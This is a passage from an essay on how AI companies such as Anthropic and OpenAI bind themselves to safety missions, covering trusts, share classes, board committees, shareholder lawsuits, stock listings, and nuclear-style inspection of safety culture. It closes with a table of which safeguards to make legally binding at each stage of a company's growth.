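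Even the trust's ordinary powers were partly secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. loops found only that the company must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which presumably gives the trust's directors time to object. Outsiders who don't know that the trust has a power can't check whether it failed to use it.

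The founders' share has its own limits. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote it, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders are most likely to split over a hard question about the mission, and public investors would then decide.

The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would go on choosing most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the directors would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. An investor who bought half the voting shares could fill only the three seats the trust doesn't control, and might need three annual elections to do it. Anthropic has also planned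 for the trust's share passing to someone not bound by the mission, in which case the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

These provisions protect the guardians' power long after the founders leave, but they can't make future trustees care about the same things the founders did. The staff who might have reminded those trustees could have left too.

### OpenAI after its restructuring

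At OpenAI, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch more directly, without replacing any directors. Normally an internal group assesses each model, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. In October 2025, when OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum explicitly authorizes the committee to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

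OpenAI's nonprofit still has to want to use its power. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly dealt with this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Aprill thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. But she pointed out that OpenAI doesn't have to publish much, so outsiders would struggle to learn whether the committee had ever seriously considered using its power.

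The restructuring removed the limits on investors' returns, which critics saw as a serious loss for the mission. Weiss is less sure, because many investors in AI companies want early access to technology or customers for their cloud services, and a cap on returns doesn't limit those gains. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds that Weiss cites, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims.

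A cap on payouts can even lead an investor to oppose a safety measure. Suppose her stake is worth $50 million and her payout is capped at that amount. A new safety feature has a 90% chance of raising the stake to $70 million, because customers trust the product more, and a 10% chance of cutting it to $30 million. Without the cap, the feature raises her expected payout to $66 million, so she supports it. With the cap, she can't gain from the feature and her expected payout falls to $48 million, so she opposes it.

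That applies only where safety is profitable. Where a dangerous launch would make the company richer, a cap does weaken the investor's motive to press for it. OpenAI gave up this protection to raise money more easily, and its replacement depends on directors being willing to say no.

### Who could go to court

Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The court will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and a reasonable person could have made it. This gives directors a great deal of freedom. Weiss adds that directors of conventional companies already have most of it, because they can usually justify caution as good for the company in the long run.

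| Duty or power | Who could enforce it | Where it relies on goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's directors must balance profit with the public benefit | Shareholders with at least $2 million in shares | Directors can balance in favour of profit and still satisfy a court |
| Anthropic's trust elects most directors | The trustees, the company and some large, long-standing shareholders | Trustees must be willing to remove a director who neglects safety |
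| OpenAI's nonprofit appoints every director | The nonprofit and the attorneys general who oversee it | Many of the same people sit on both boards |
| OpenAI's committee can halt a release | The committee, backed by California's attorney general | Nobody can make it use the power |
| Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks | California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Companies write the frameworks and can revise them |

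One clear advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that it gives public officials a role, though they may not do much with it. Weiss cites research suggesting that attorneys general enforce nonprofit law weakly, partly because they have few resources. The officials can also agree to loosen the terms, and an expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to do so to make a stock market listing easier. But OpenAI would have to ask officials who answer to voters, which is harder to do quietly than changing a company policy.

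SB 53's fines, at up to $1 million for each violation, are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's listing made its directors easier to sue. While the company was private, shareholders needed a 2% stake to sue, which would have cost about $19 billion at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Now they need only $2 million of stock, which was roughly 20,600 shares on the first day of trading. Many employees own far more than that, and so could a charity that received a gift of stock. A shareholder who sued would still probably lose, but she might obtain internal documents, and the threat of that could make directors record their reasons more carefully.

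The listing also made the company less dependent on any single backer. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors who dislike a safety delay can sell their shares, but they can't take back the money the company raised or vote the founders out. In the prospectus, the company warns Class A shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

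Investors seem willing to accept this. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Weiss worries that unusual structures scare off the investors that responsible companies need. Anthropic's sale is an obvious counterexample, but an exceptional one, because a startup with ten employees and no revenue can't dictate terms the way the fastest-growing company in its industry can.

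The market can put pressure on Anthropic without a vote. The company's third-quarter revenue grew 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz described as "not good growth" by its standards. A listed company has to report such figures every quarter. Dina (2026) reports in *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. That gave them some independence but left most of their wealth exposed to a disappointing quarter.

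Securities law creates another incentive. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety tests risks a lawsuit, so its public statements should become more accurate. They may also become vaguer, because vague promises are harder to prove false. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An employee who wants to know what the company would give up may learn more from its older, less careful documents.

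Anthropic also uses an exemption for companies in which one holder controls the board. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to run the committee that nominates directors, but the exemption allows Daniela Amodei to sit on it. A listing therefore brings Anthropic less outside supervision than it would bring most companies.

### Law that inspects culture

Regulators can try to inspect culture, as nuclear regulators have, rather than ignore it or replace it with rules. The idea of "safety culture" spread through the nuclear industry after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which international investigators blamed partly on the attitudes of the people who ran the plant.

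The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took safety culture more seriously after a near miss in Ohio. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had wanted an earlier inspection, but the operator had persuaded it to let the plant run for several more weeks. Investigators later concluded that the operator had put production ahead of safety.

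In a 2011 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defined safety culture as the values and behaviours that come from a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". It listed nine traits, including a questioning attitude and an environment where people feel free to raise concerns. The statement is not a regulation, so the NRC can't fine a plant for lacking these traits.

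Inspectors instead work backwards from faults they can prove. Under a system the NRC introduced in 2006, an inspector who finds a valve in the wrong position also records what contributed to the mistake, such as a habit of skipping written procedures. One such finding means little, but if the same habit turns up behind many faults, the NRC raises it with the operator and can request an assessment of the plant's safety culture. At the plants with the worst records, the NRC carries out its own assessment, using interviews, group discussions and observation of people at work.

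An AI regulator could copy this method. If an inspector found that a company had finished three safety tests after the launches they were meant to inform, she could ask why each was late. Three unrelated accidents would suggest poor planning, but if managers had moved the launch to an earlier date every time, they would have shown that they valued launching early more than having the test results first.

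David Manheim, a researcher who studies risk and policy, doubts that the approach transfers easily. In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), he points to three obstacles: people in AI disagree about which risks matter most, the field has few standard safety practices, and an organisation's culture is hard to change.

The first two obstacles affect the inspector directly. She knows which way a valve should point because engineers settled that decades ago, but there is no agreed standard for how much testing is enough for a model that can do things no earlier model could. She might record a safety team's long argument as confusion when it showed the questioning attitude she had hoped to find.

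Unlike a power station, an AI company may also lose many of its customers if a competitor launches a month earlier. Nuclear inspectors work full-time at each plant and can compare it with others that have run for decades. By the time an AI inspector understood how a company tested one model, the company might be selling the next.

These are good reasons not to import the nine traits and score companies on them. They are weaker reasons against comparing a company's conduct with its own published rules, as SB 53 already does in a limited way. An inspector doesn't need a theory of catastrophic risk to notice that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But companies could respond by promising less, so the inspector would also need some power to object when a company made a promise easier to keep. Staff can also rehearse for an inspector as readily as candidates rehearse for a culture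 interview, though dates, test logs and records of overruled objections are harder to fake.

### Small AI safety startups

Most companies founded to make AI safer sell tools for testing, monitoring or understanding models, and don't build frontier models themselves. They rarely have a trust or special shares, so they depend even more on their founders' intentions. Their customers are often the companies they are supposed to make safer. A firm that earns half its income from testing one developer's models will find it hard to publish a damning result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, avoids part of this problem by taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has to rely on donors instead.

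People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether such startups tend to drift from their missions. Those who think they do often cite OpenAI and Anthropic, which began with worries about safety and now compete to build the most capable models. Some add Mechanize, whose three founders left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI trends, and announced in 2025 that they wanted to automate all work. Conjecture, a London startup founded to work on AI alignment, faced a related complaint in 2023, when anonymous critics argued that it had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety.

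None of these cases proves much about a small company that sells safety tools. OpenAI and Anthropic needed billions of dollars to train models, an expense a testing firm doesn't have. Mechanize's founders started it as a new company with an openly stated aim, so it has not drifted from its mission. The complaint about Conjecture was that it lacked a plan, which does not show that it had abandoned its purpose. People are also more likely to remember companies that changed direction than ones that kept selling the same testing software.

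A fair test of mission drift would start with a list of every startup founded for AI safety in a given period, including those that closed. Suppose there were 30, and six had moved to work with little connection to safety. The observed rate would be 20%, but with so few companies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. Startups often change their products, so the researcher would also need to know how often similar companies without a mission moved away from their original work. Until someone does this research, founders should treat drift as a serious risk but not as an established pattern.

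The founders can easily act on that risk because they still own the company. They have the most power until they accept outside money, as DeepMind's founders did before the sale to Google. They could put in the charter that no customer may stop them from reporting a serious danger to the authorities. A customer's objection to that clause would also help them judge the contract.

### What to make binding, and when

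A company should make a safeguard legally binding if it can describe a breach in advance and expects that somebody will want to commit it. A ban on contracts that silence former employees meets both conditions. "Use good judgement about new risks" meets only the second, so it has to stay informal. Some decisions fall between these cases because nobody can specify the right answer, but everybody can agree on who decides, what evidence they must see and how much notice they must give before changing the procedure. Founders can make those rules legally binding and leave the decision itself to people's judgement.

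The timing of a legal limit matters as much as its content. A founder loses little by accepting one before she has investors, but may find it impossible to accept once it would cost billions. Limits that are too strict are also dangerous. If OpenAI's founders had irrevocably promised in 2015 to publish every model, the company might now have to release systems that criminals could use to attack software. Its certificate of incorporation promised openness only "when applicable", which let the company change course if openness proved to be a mistake, but also gave it an excuse to be less open for other reasons.

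The table applies this to four stages of a company's growth. The safeguards accumulate, so a publicly listed company should still have those it adopted when it was just two founders.

| Stage | Leave informal | Make binding | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two founders | Which research to pursue, and how to judge each new risk | The mission in the charter, and who decides if the founders disagree or one leaves | Neither can name a profitable product the company would refuse to sell |
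| First outside money | How founders explain delays to investors | Public benefit status, and a guardian's right to appoint directors and see test results | The founders shorten a test because the next investor is waiting |
| Rapid hiring | Culture interviews, open argument and the founders' example | Who must approve a launch, a route to the board, and exit contracts that allow criticism | New staff can't describe a launch the company delayed, or safety staff leave much faster than others |
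| Public listing | How staff and directors weigh dangers that no rule foresaw | Published terms for overriding the guardians, a deadline for filling their vacant seats, and an outside reviewer's access | A guardian's seat stays empty, or a rule changes shortly before the launch it would have delayed |
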